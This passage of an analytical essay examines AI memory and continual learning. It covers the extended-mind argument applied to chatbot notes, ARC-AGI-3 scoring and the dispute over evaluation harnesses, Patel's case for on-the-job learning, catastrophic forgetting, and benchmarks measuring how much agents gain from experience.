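Repeated experience therefore left traces in H.M.'s brain, but it leaves none in a model with fixed weights. *Real AGI*, an essay that defines AGI partly by continuous learning, distinguishes several kinds of human learning and matches working memory with the context window, memory for particular events with stored text, and the slow learning of facts and habits with changes to the weights. H.M. lost most of his memory for events but kept some of the slow learning, whereas a chatbot with saved notes has an imperfect memory for events and no slow learning.

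### Otto's notebook

*Memento and Large Language Models* (Boaz, 2023) compares ChatGPT with the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes, photographs and tattoos to tell his future self the most important facts. Philosophers have long asked whether such notes are a substitute for memory or a form of it. "The Extended Mind" (1998), by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, gives the best-known argument that they are a form of memory.

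Clark and Chalmers imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything important in a notebook that he always carries, so he looks up the address and then sets off. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because the notebook does for him what biological memory does for her. They regard Otto's need to read the information as a superficial difference.

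Clark and Chalmers don't extend this to everything a person could look up. Otto always has the notebook and routinely uses it. He can get at the information easily and trusts it without checking. He also wrote it down because he had once accepted it, although they are less sure that this last condition is necessary. An encyclopedia in a distant library meets none of these conditions.

Saved notes in a chatbot meet most of these conditions. When the harness inserts the notes into every session, they are always available and the model reads them before it does anything else. Having to read them matters even less for the model than for Otto, because the current conversation also reaches the model as text in the context window. The model normally trusts the notes, and the failures that *PersistBench* tests for come partly from trusting and using them too readily. The notes less clearly meet the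 last condition, because separate software may have written them or someone may have altered them.

Internet search fits the argument much less well than private notes do, because its results come from strangers and the model has never accepted them before. The ban in Appendix F treats search and private notes alike if it covers both, but only the notes could count as the system's own memory under Clark and Chalmers's conditions. A retrieval store falls in between, because a passage that its search rarely finds is not easily available.

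Their argument supports counting an inserted note as something the system remembers, but it doesn't establish that notes can do everything memory does. Otto can use his notebook to find the museum, but a notebook full of instructions would not make him a good pianist. The argument also doesn't rebut Corkin's observation that H.M. still lacked much of what he had lost, even with outside help. An evaluator could accept the argument and still fail a note-keeping system on a task it can't perform using its notes.

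### The copy, the account or the model

Tests of human memory don't have to specify who must remember, because the person who learns something is the same person who is tested later. A language model, however, can run as thousands of copies at once, each serving a different user. When a user says a system "remembers" something, the information might be stored in the running copy, the user's account or the model that all users share.

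A running copy's context lasts only as long as its session. The notes that *PersistBench* describes belong to one user and are available to any copy that later serves that account. But if the software saves notes only when a session ends, another conversation that the user opens before then will lack them. Changes to the weights could apply to one account, through a separate adapter, or to all users.

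The table shows who would benefit from something a user taught the system on Monday.

| Where the information is | Same user on Tuesday | A different user | Same user after the developer replaces the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context of the running copy | No, if the session has ended | No | No |
| Notes saved for the account | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adapter trained for the account | Yes | No | Usually not, because it fits only the old model |
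| Weights shared by all users | Yes | Yes | Only if the new model builds on the changed weights |

Notes have the advantage in the last column. After an upgrade, the assistant may still use a returning user's preferences, although a different model is now reading the notes. This counts as remembering if only the account must persist, but not if the model must.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not explicitly choose between these. Their preference task ties each rule to a particular user, project or role, and questions such as "What topic did we discuss yesterday with her?" make sense only within one relationship. Account-level memory would meet their requirement if it took a form they accept. If a company updated the shared weights after every conversation, its model might pass the same tests but reveal one customer's plans to another.

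Human professionals learn from experience while keeping their clients' information confidential, a combination that neither arrangement provides by itself. A lawyer who has handled fifty divorces, for example, is better at the fifty-first and still keeps the first fifty clients' secrets. Storing notes separately for each account protects confidentiality, but the system can't use what it learns from one user to serve another better. To test for both, an evaluator would have to teach the system through some users' accounts, then have other users check whether it has improved and whether it reveals the first users' information.

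## ARC-AGI-3 and the dispute over what a model may carry forward

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill at almost any single task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A Go program, for example, can practice on more games than a person could play in many lifetimes. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns skills that nobody prepared it for. On this view, if two players start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, the one who needed less practice is more intelligent.

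Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation with Mike Knoop. The foundation runs a series of tests based on this idea and defines AGI as the ability to learn anything a person can learn, just as efficiently.

Memory affects any such test, because a player who forgets what earlier moves revealed has to discover it again and so looks like a slow learner. The dispute over ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's latest test, is about how much of its own earlier work a model may see while it is still playing, regardless of what it would remember after the session.

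### A sum over every environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed a more general measure in 2007. In their account, an agent receives observations and rewards from an environment and responds with actions. Its intelligence is its performance across every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*μ*, *π*)

*π* is the agent, and the sum runs over all computable environments *μ*. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K* is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so a 10-bit program gives a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program gives about one millionth. Fast learners score higher because they collect more reward, but the formula doesn't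 measure learning separately.

Nobody can compute this score. To establish *K*, evaluators would have to show that no shorter program simulates the same environment, but no general method can determine whether a program will ever finish. Evaluators could keep finding shorter programs without knowing whether they had found the shortest one. *K* also depends on the choice of programming language, and Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that this makes the measure "entirely subjective". Majumdar found a less extreme dependence on the distribution of tasks.

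Legg and Hutter's formula also doesn't account for how much computing an agent uses. Michael Timothy Bennett's 2025 overview of AGI, by contrast, defines intelligence as adaptation with limited resources. Bennett defines AGI as an "artificial scientist", a system that can investigate the world as a human scientist does.

Chollet's formula for intelligence also relies on program length, so evaluators cannot calculate it exactly either. The ARC tests are a practical substitute that replaces the infinite range of environments with a small set that some people design by hand and others try out.

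### From grids to games

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) shows a few pairs of colored grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that every puzzle has a different rule and requires only ideas that children typically acquire before age four, such as simple counting and what an object is. The winning entry in the 2025 competition solved only 24 percent of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but by November 2026 ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

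Preparation may explain part of that rise. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report, describes how a developer could have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct ARC code for turning numbers into colors, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test. The foundation concluded that the model had probably seen a lot of ARC data in training. A system prepared this way acquires much of the skill before the test begins, which is what Chollet wanted to rule out.

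ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 short games. Players see a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so reflexes do not matter. Players are given no explanation of the rules or the goal, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. In the game cd82, for example, players have to discover that one key rotates a container, that another dips it in paint, and that the aim is to copy a small picture shown in the corner.

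Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far. The designers tested the games with programs that pressed keys at random, and rejected games that these programs won too often.

The foundation divides the games into three sets: 25 public games that anyone can play, 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private games for its competition. The public games are easier, and developers can study them, so public and semi-private scores are not comparable. To demonstrate the problem, the foundation released a program that scores 100 percent on the public games by replaying human moves.

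### The people behind the baseline

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests of 458 members of the public in San Francisco. They received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had never seen or trained for the games and had one attempt at each. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who finished it. If an even number of players finished, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle counts.

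This baseline is higher than a typical participant's performance because it excludes people who never finished a level. The foundation describes the games as 100 percent solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people solved each one. But in the published data for the public set, players completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48 percent on those games under the official formula.

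ARC-AGI-2 has the same ambiguity. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that the listed human score of 100 percent is misleading and should be about 53 percent. A model can therefore score well below 100 percent and still do better than most of the people who tried the test.

### Scoring a level by its actions

The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the baseline. If *h* is the human number of actions for a level and *a* is the model's, the level score is

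*S* = min((*h* / *a*)², 1.15)

Suppose the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 20. Its score is (10/20)², or 0.25. With 100 actions it would score 0.01. With 9 actions the square would be 1.23, which is capped at 1.15 so that one lucky shortcut doesn't distort a game's result.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* applies the cap to the final level score. *OPINE-World* (2026), a paper about an agent built for these games, describes the official scoring program as doing the same. An equation in the technical report instead applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a score of 1.32.

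A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, with level 1 counting once, level 2 twice and so on. In a five-level game, the last level carries 5/15, or a third, of the weight, so a model that completes only the first four can score at most 66.7 percent, however efficiently it plays. The overall score is the average of the game scores.

The overall score depends on how many actions a model takes as well as how many games it solves. A model would score 25 percent if it finished every game with twice the baseline number of actions on each level, or if it played a quarter of the games perfectly and failed the rest from the start.

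Only actions count toward the score, so a model can reason for an hour before each move without losing points. The foundation chose actions as a single measure that works for both people and machines. The number of actions is a reasonable measure of how much experience a player needed, which is what Chollet's definition is about, but it doesn't measure how much thinking the player did.

To save money, the foundation stops a run when the model has used five times the human number of actions on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, because a level finished that slowly would earn only about 4 percent. The loss on that level is small, but stopping also prevents the model from reaching later levels, which carry more weight, so a model that started slowly and eventually understood the game would lose much more than 4 percent.

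### What the harness discarded

When the test was released, no leading model reached 1 percent on the semi-private set. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5, released soon afterwards, scored 0.43 percent. The foundation also studied 160 recorded games by GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The models often identified what a key did but not its purpose. They mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris and Breakout. Sometimes they won a level by luck and carried a false theory into the next.

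The two models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea, but then kept reconsidering what kind of game it was playing.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 29, 2026) offers another explanation for results like these. It examines a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8 percent on the semi-private set. The model reasons in private text before each reply, but the official harness discarded that reasoning after every move and kept only the record of the game and the model's brief visible notes. The model had access to its past moves but not to the plan behind them, so it had to interpret the game again on each turn.

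The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame of 64 by 64 cells takes 4,096 characters, so the conversation could hold at most about 42 frames. The technical report mentions a level that requires about 50 actions, and by the end of such a level, a model could no longer see the first frames.

OpenAI changed both settings. It used retained reasoning, which keeps the model's private reasoning available on later moves, and compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter version instead of deleting its oldest part. With both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public set rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

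OpenAI ran this experiment itself and had an interest in the result, but it used settings that any developer can turn on. The published scores do not show how much each setting contributed. They also cover only the public games, so they do not show how the settings would have affected the model's 7.8 percent score on the harder set.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard procedure without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. The Decoder considered it an open question whether the foundation had connected to OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features available in Anthropic's. If so, the standard procedure may have put some companies' models at a disadvantage.

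### Astra under two harnesses

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the context features the model's developer designed, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on the semi-private set at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies.

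| Reasoning effort | Standard, percent | Provider Adapter, percent | Standard, cost to nearest $100 | Provider Adapter, cost to nearest $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | $49,800 | $23,500 |

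Reasoning effort changed the score by as much as 45 points with the standard harness, but by only 3 with the adapter. A model that keeps its earlier conclusions has less to work out on each move. Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter and no reasoning effort, compared with 62.7 percent with the standard harness and maximum effort.

The gap narrowed partly because Astra solved nearly everything with the adapter, which left little room for extra reasoning to help. On harder games, reasoning effort might matter again even if the model kept its state.

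In the bottom row, with effort at "none", Astra should have had little private reasoning to retain, yet the adapter still raised its score by more than 61 points. Better handling of the game's history may therefore have mattered more than retained reasoning, at least at that setting. This is only an inference, because the foundation did not test the two features separately.

Astra also did better in the standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, Astra may have done that thinking privately and lost it.

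Some news coverage, including an earlier TNW article, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. TNW corrected the comparison in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Only Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra's best was 62.7 percent. That score and Sol's are both for the semi-private set, so comparing them is fair, and the difference still shows a very large improvement in the model.

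The adapter runs also contradicted ARC Prize's prediction that even an AI able to solve the games would need more exploration than people. Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and on average about half as many. The foundation found that once a leading model understands a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as people.

Astra's 99.9 percent run cost about $342 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid people about $13 per attempt. Under a definition that counts computing as a resource, as Bennett's does, Astra could therefore rank below the people it beat on action efficiency.

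The harness can also change which model comes first. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 percent with an adapter but scored 70.3 percent with the standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 percent with an adapter and 49.8 percent without one.

### One interface for every model, or each model as its users get it

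The foundation argues for a minimal harness mainly because specialized software can hide how little a model has learned to do for itself. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested those harnesses on the other public games. With one of them, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one game but stayed at 0 on another. The higher score was partly due to the intelligence of the people who designed the harness.

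This is a good reason to exclude harnesses tailored to the games, but a weak one to exclude retained reasoning and compaction, which OpenAI uses in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex for all kinds of work. Nobody adapted these methods to cd82, and they also helped Astra on semi-private games that its developers were not supposed to have seen.

The technical report anticipates this kind of change. It says that written reasoning began as an outside technique for getting better answers from a model, and that companies later built it into the models they sold. It expects companies to do the same with the best general ideas from harness research. Once a feature is built in, the foundation counts it as part of the model, so the line between a model and its harness depends on what each company puts behind its interface.

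OpenAI argues that evaluators should test a model as people use it. Its models learn in training to rely on earlier reasoning, and its products keep that reasoning. Removing it produces a score for a system that hardly anyone would choose to run. This argument is persuasive if the test is meant to measure what the product can do.

This approach is weak because each company chooses its own conditions. If one company's adapter summarizes history better than another's, the scores no longer compare the models alone. Evaluators also cannot read the retained reasoning, whereas they can check the visible notes that the standard harness leaves. ARC Prize now labels results with the harness that produced them, which is better than choosing one harness because the scores measure different things.

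OpenAI has the better case on the comparison with people. The foundation emphasizes that people and models received the same instructions and information about the games. But throughout a game, people could also remember what they had seen, what they had concluded and what they planned to do next. They had no notepad, so they depended on those memories.

The foundation's human baseline comes from individuals who played the whole game themselves. The standard harness puts a model in a position closer to that of a relay team, in which a new player takes over after every move with the recent screens and whatever notes earlier players left. Such a team might learn the game, but its score would depend heavily on how well its members wrote notes.

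The adapter does not make the conditions identical for models and people either, because a model can retain its earlier reasoning word for word, while a person forgets some of theirs. But compaction, like human memory, keeps the main points and loses detail. Retaining reasoning within a game is closer to what the human players did than discarding it after every move.

In another experiment, the foundation let Astra write and run its own programs. For one maze game, the model wrote separate tools for finding routes, fighting guards and predicting patrol movements. The human players had no comparable tools, so the foundation treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

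ARC Prize maintains that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. This is reasonable for a system that may have to work with whatever interface it gets, and writing good notes is a useful skill. But it adds a requirement to the foundation's own definition, which requires learning as efficiently as a person, and the people who set the baseline did not have to meet the added requirement.

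### Why a perfect score is not proof of AGI

In April 2026, when leading models scored below 1 percent, the foundation cited the gap between them and people as evidence that AGI had not arrived. When Astra closed the gap, the foundation declined to conclude that AGI had arrived, and Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The two positions are consistent if success on ARC-AGI-3 is necessary for AGI but not sufficient, and the foundation had warned at the start that a top score would not be proof of AGI.

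Its main reason is that the games are much simpler than the world. They have fixed rules, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Each level has a definite end, and nothing happens while the player thinks. A system that learns such games quickly might still struggle to learn a job with vague aims, where the results of a decision take months to appear.

Training is another reason for caution about Astra's result. The foundation keeps most of its games private, but it cannot see everything a company used to train its model. A developer could generate many similar games and train on those, as the technical report suggests may have happened with the earlier puzzles. The model would then already have much of the relevant skill, and its low action count would be weaker evidence of how fast it learns something new. The foundation has published no evidence that this explains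 Astra's result.

Chollet wrote in December 2024 that AGI will be here when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This stopping point responds to the fair objection that a series which replaces each test once AI passes it would never show that AGI has arrived. The criterion resembles Legg's proposal to search for a system's weak points, and it makes each new test another attempt to find one.

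That stopping point works only if the tasks remain easy for ordinary people. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with a focus on inventing new ideas instead of applying known ones. If most people could not do the new tasks, a model's failure would not show that it falls short of human-level intelligence, just as failing to write a Pulitzer-caliber book would not.

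## Learning on the job as a requirement

An assistant can remember that a client rejected last month's report for being too long and still write another long one. It would pass a recall test without having improved at its job. Improving requires continual learning, which means gaining lasting knowledge or skill from experience without losing earlier abilities.

### Patel's argument

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, made the best-known case that AI can't replace most workers until it learns on the job. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) describes spending more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his show by tidying automatic transcripts, picking out clips to post and helping draft essays. These are short tasks that begin and end in text, so they should suit a language model, but Patel rated the results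 five out of ten and still hired a person for the transcripts.

Patel's main complaint was that the models did not improve over time. His human editors became very good by noticing what his audience liked and thinking about how to improve. Within a session, a model's suggestions for the next paragraph became useful after Patel rewrote its bad paragraphs and showed it the new versions, but the improvement disappeared when the session ended.

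Patel doubts that written instructions can replace this kind of learning. He compares them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at her first mistake and writing notes for the next one, who has never played either. Automatic summaries have a similar weakness. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, would often undo an improvement that it and Patel had worked out together, because the summary of their session left out the reason for the change.

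In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel writes that because models don't yet learn on the job, AI companies pay for practice environments that teach them one skill at a time, such as browsing the web or building financial models in Excel. People don't have to rehearse every program they might use. Patel concludes that either models will soon learn such skills on the job, which would make this training pointless, or they won't, and AGI is not close.

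Patel also describes a dinner with a biologist who had been examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel answers that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that building a training program for every small task in every workplace would cost more than it saved.

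The companies' spending is weak evidence for Patel's conclusion. A company that expected its models to learn on the job in three years would still want to sell something useful this year. The biologist's case is more persuasive, because no company can train a model in advance on details that exist in only one laboratory.

Patel defines AGI roughly as the ability to automate 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs completely. The definition doesn't mention learning, but he claims a system would need to learn to meet it. A system that did all those jobs without learning would still count as AGI and would prove that claim wrong. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person.

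### Why new lessons can erase old skills

The obvious way to make a model learn from its work is to keep training its weights. But many skills depend on the same weights, and training adjusts them only to improve answers to the current examples. The model can therefore get worse at things it learned from earlier examples.

A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows the problem. Its answer to a question is the sum of the weights the question uses. The old question uses both weights and has a correct answer of 2, which the model gives when both are 1. A new question uses only *a* and has a correct answer of 3. Training on the new question alone raises *a* to 3 and leaves *b* at 1. The model now answers the new question correctly, but its answer to the old one has changed from 2 to 4.

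Neural networks can lose what they learned earlier when they are trained on something new. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since 1989. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that further training on instructions can damage a language model's reasoning, reading comprehension and knowledge of a subject.

One remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. In the toy model, setting *a* to 3 and *b* to −1 answers both questions correctly, but training optimizes for that solution only if the old question is still among the examples. Replay is harder with a real language model because the developer adding a skill may not have the original training data.

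Another remedy is an adapter, which in the toy model would keep *a* and *b* at 1 and add a separate correction of 2 to *a*. The model gets the old answer wrong again while the adapter is loaded, but removing the adapter restores it. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) cites earlier work showing that adapters learn less than full retraining but also forget less. The paper's own small model learned from user feedback through an adapter and replayed recent lessons, but it still forgot when the lessons covered its skills unevenly.

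Companies can also collect experience and periodically train a new version of the model on it, which lets them include old material and test the result before release. But a user's correction may have no effect for months, and training shared weights on customers' work raises the confidentiality problem described earlier.

A model that learns within its context doesn't forget what it already knew, because its weights stay fixed, and a single example is often enough. But *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) notes that the improvement lasts only as long as the feedback stays in the context.

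Patel's later essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, describes the trade-off in terms of storage. When Meta's Llama 3 70B reads a conversation, it stores about 320 kilobytes of working data for each token. Its weights have room for only about 0.075 bits per training token, roughly 35 million times less. The context preserves far more detail from each example, but Patel argues that it can't keep growing through months of work. People compress their experience into intuitions and general knowledge, and he thinks AI will have to do the same in its weights.

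### Teaching a model with its own better answers

Self-distillation is meant to move what a model has learned in context into its weights. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses one model in two roles. The "teacher" receives a question along with an expert's worked example, while the "student" receives only the question. The student writes an answer, and training adjusts the student's weights to bring its predictions at each step of the answer closer to the teacher's.

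The method depends on the teacher being better than the student. In one test of choosing the right software tool for a request, a small model solved 42 percent of the problems alone and all of them when it saw the matching demonstration. The teacher's predictions also stayed closer to the original model's than those of a model trained to copy the demonstrations directly. This matters because smaller changes tend to cause less forgetting.

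Shenfeld and colleagues taught one model three skills in sequence. With self-distillation, the model learned each skill and kept the earlier ones, whereas ordinary training on the demonstrations made it worse at each skill once it started the next. This is good evidence that forgetting isn't inevitable, but learning three skills from prepared demonstrations is very different from six months of office work, where much of the feedback is vague and some of it is wrong.

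Rich Sutton, a pioneer of training AI through rewards, goes further and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He has a stake in being right because he co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously.

### The same agent with and without its past

A high score late in a series of tasks doesn't prove that an agent learned from the earlier ones, because it might have done just as well without them. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore run each system twice on the same tasks, once with its history and once starting afresh each time. They calculate

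gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without its history and 55 with it has gained 15 of the 60 points available, or 25 percent.

In one of the six domains, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing labels. For example, prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for other products. An agent that works this out early needs fewer searches later. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

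Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context window and no special memory software did best, capturing 25.4 percent of the possible gain. The same model with a notepad captured 18.2 percent. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems, but GPT-5.4 gained about 20 percent both with plain context and with a memory system called Mem0. None of the systems updated its weights, so the results don't show whether methods like self-distillation would do better.

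*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with newer agents doing machine-learning research. The agents worked through series of three to five related problems, such as forecasting electricity use, with 30 minutes per problem. One copy of the agent kept its conversation, code and results from earlier problems, while the other started each problem without them. The table shows how many more points the first copy scored than the second, on a 100-point scale. The "progress" score rewards finding good solutions early, and the "final" score covers only the solution submitted at the end.

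| Agent | Gain in progress | Gain in final result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

Experience made every agent faster, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended up with clearly better work. Agents with experience led by an average of 24 points a quarter of the way through the time limit, but by only 1.2 points at the deadline. Most of the benefit came from reaching a first working solution sooner or from making that first solution better. The agents did not generally get better at refining it afterwards. They seem to have learned their way around the working environment, but not yet how to do better research. However, the series were short, and the researchers ran most of the comparisons only once.

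The largest test of professional work, *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), has 120 series of five linked assignments. In one series, an engineer reviews an old chip design, diagnoses a bug, patches it, checks the design's security and writes a notice for customers. An agent must satisfy every item on a checklist before it receives the next assignment. The best of 17 set-ups, Claude Code with Opus 5, completed 47.7 percent of the assignments when allowed one revision after feedback. The typical set-up passed the first assignment in 62.5 percent of the series but completed all five in 8.3 percent.

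That drop does not by itself show a failure to learn, because an agent with a fixed 62.5 percent chance of passing each assignment would complete all five only 9.5 percent of the time (0.625 to the fifth power). The later assignments also have longer checklists. The researchers acknowledge that isolating learning would require repeating the test and erasing the agent's memory before each series. Feedback and a second attempt together raised the typical set-up's completion rate by 5.3 points, and part of that gain may come from trying again.

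Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, report larger gains on simulated banking requests. After each failure, the agent received the correct sequence of actions and wrote itself a rule for next time. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate was 39.7 percent with memory and 24.8 percent without. But the agent faced each of the 97 requests four times, so a rule could contain the answer to a request that later came back. That makes this closer to a test of recall than a test of improvement at banking. Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system.

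### Learning the wrong lesson

Several experiments suggest that agents find it harder to choose good lessons than to store them. Many agents keep "skills", written procedures that they revise after each task. *EvoGuard* (2026) examined 900 revisions by a model trained specifically to write them and found that 40 percent performed worse than the version they replaced. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), a skill that helped with one type of programming repair could harm overall performance if the agent also retrieved it for other types.

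Adding more memory software doesn't reliably improve learning on the job. *SCLATE* (2026) ran ten models through 30 simulated workdays using a test from *MetaClaw* (2026), in which an office's rules develop through user feedback. Agents with memory always did better than agents without it. But adding a separate memory system to the one built into the agent's harness lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons.

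Stronger models may also gain less from experience. In *EASE* (2026), continuing to update an agent's skills during use raised its success rate by 5.9 points with the smallest of three models, but by only 2.4 with the largest. Strong models may have little left to learn from these tasks. A test of Patel's claim therefore needs tasks that depend on facts no model could have learned in training, such as how a particular laboratory prepares its slides.

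### What products already learn

AI products learn from use in narrower ways than Patel has in mind. His later essay gives the example of Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers and updates its weights according to which suggestions they accept. It learns from more than 400 million requests a day, but every user gets the same updated model. Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex can learn about an individual user's work, but through saved memories and written skills, as *Continual Learning Exam* explains.

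Patel wants a combination of the two, in which a model learns a lasting skill for one workplace from the small amount of feedback available there. In December 2025 he expected a company to release something called "continual learning" within a year, and he expected human-level learning to take another five to ten years.

### Three replies to Patel

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert replied that AI doesn't have to learn the way people do. He expected longer contexts, better retrieval and stronger reasoning to produce systems that seem to users to be learning continually. By one estimate, everything he had published in his newsletter came to about 500,000 tokens, which some models could already read at once. In *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, he says that learning by updating a model's weights would need a much less predictable breakthrough.

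Lambert is right that a definition of AGI shouldn't require the weights to change. An employer cares whether the work improves, even if the improvement comes from a file. His reply works best where the relevant knowledge is already written down. A newsletter's archive shows what its author published, but may not explain why the author rejected other drafts. The experiments partly support him. Plain context was the best method in *Continual Learning Bench*, but it captured only a quarter of the possible gain.

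The writer Zvi Mowshowitz disputed Patel's claim that today's models would not transform the economy if progress stopped, arguing that people would reorganize work around what the models could do. He pointed out that employers spend years training staff, while hardly anyone had put comparable effort into a model. He suggested that Patel could start each session with examples of his past edits, and that programmers could record the reason for an optimization in the code itself.

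This is a good answer to Patel's economic claim, but it mostly doesn't address his point about replacing workers. Patel thought that up to a quarter of white-collar employment could disappear without further progress, which would be an enormous change. Mowshowitz's remedies require someone to notice what the model needs to know and write it down. That is worthwhile when thousands of people do the same job, but less so for the biologist's slides.

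Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of Patel's essay but thought the gaps were a matter of degree. People learn at work largely by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Models can do this too, but they are worse at judging their own work and need more examples. Greenblatt added that on most useful tasks, other weaknesses held models back first. In mid-2025 they could not match what a programmer could do in three hours, usually because they got confused rather than because they had failed to learn on the job.

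That limit has since moved, because Anthropic's Mythos preview could usually complete software tasks of about that length. As models make fewer other mistakes, failure to learn should become the main obstacle in more jobs, unless learning improves just as fast. A difference of degree can also be decisive, since no manager will correct a model ten thousand times to teach it what an employee learns from ten corrections.

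### Improvement per hour of feedback

If the gap is a matter of degree, evaluators can measure it. A fair test would give a system and a group of new employees the same unfamiliar job, with the same supervisors and the same number of hours of feedback. The system's learning ratio would be

*L* = (*S*₁ − *S*₀) / (*E*₁ − *E*₀)

where *S*₀ and *S*₁ are the system's scores before and after the feedback, and *E*₀ and *E*₁ are the median new employee's. A ratio of 1 means that the system improves as much as the employee for each hour of a supervisor's time, and that would be a reasonable threshold for a definition based on human ability.

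Two further conditions would keep the ratio from being misleading. Evaluators should measure the second score a week later, in a new session and on new assignments, so that the system can't succeed with just the old context or a stored answer. The system could keep notes or an adapter if it normally does so. Evaluators should also retest its earlier skills and fail it if they have declined more than the employees' skills have.

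An invented example compares a strong beginner that never improves with a weaker one that does. Each score is the number of acceptable drafts out of 100.

| Hours of feedback | Static system | Learning system | New employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 50 | 45 |
| 10 | 75 | 60 | 65 |
| 25 | 75 | 75 | 95 |
| 40 | 75 | 90 | 95 |

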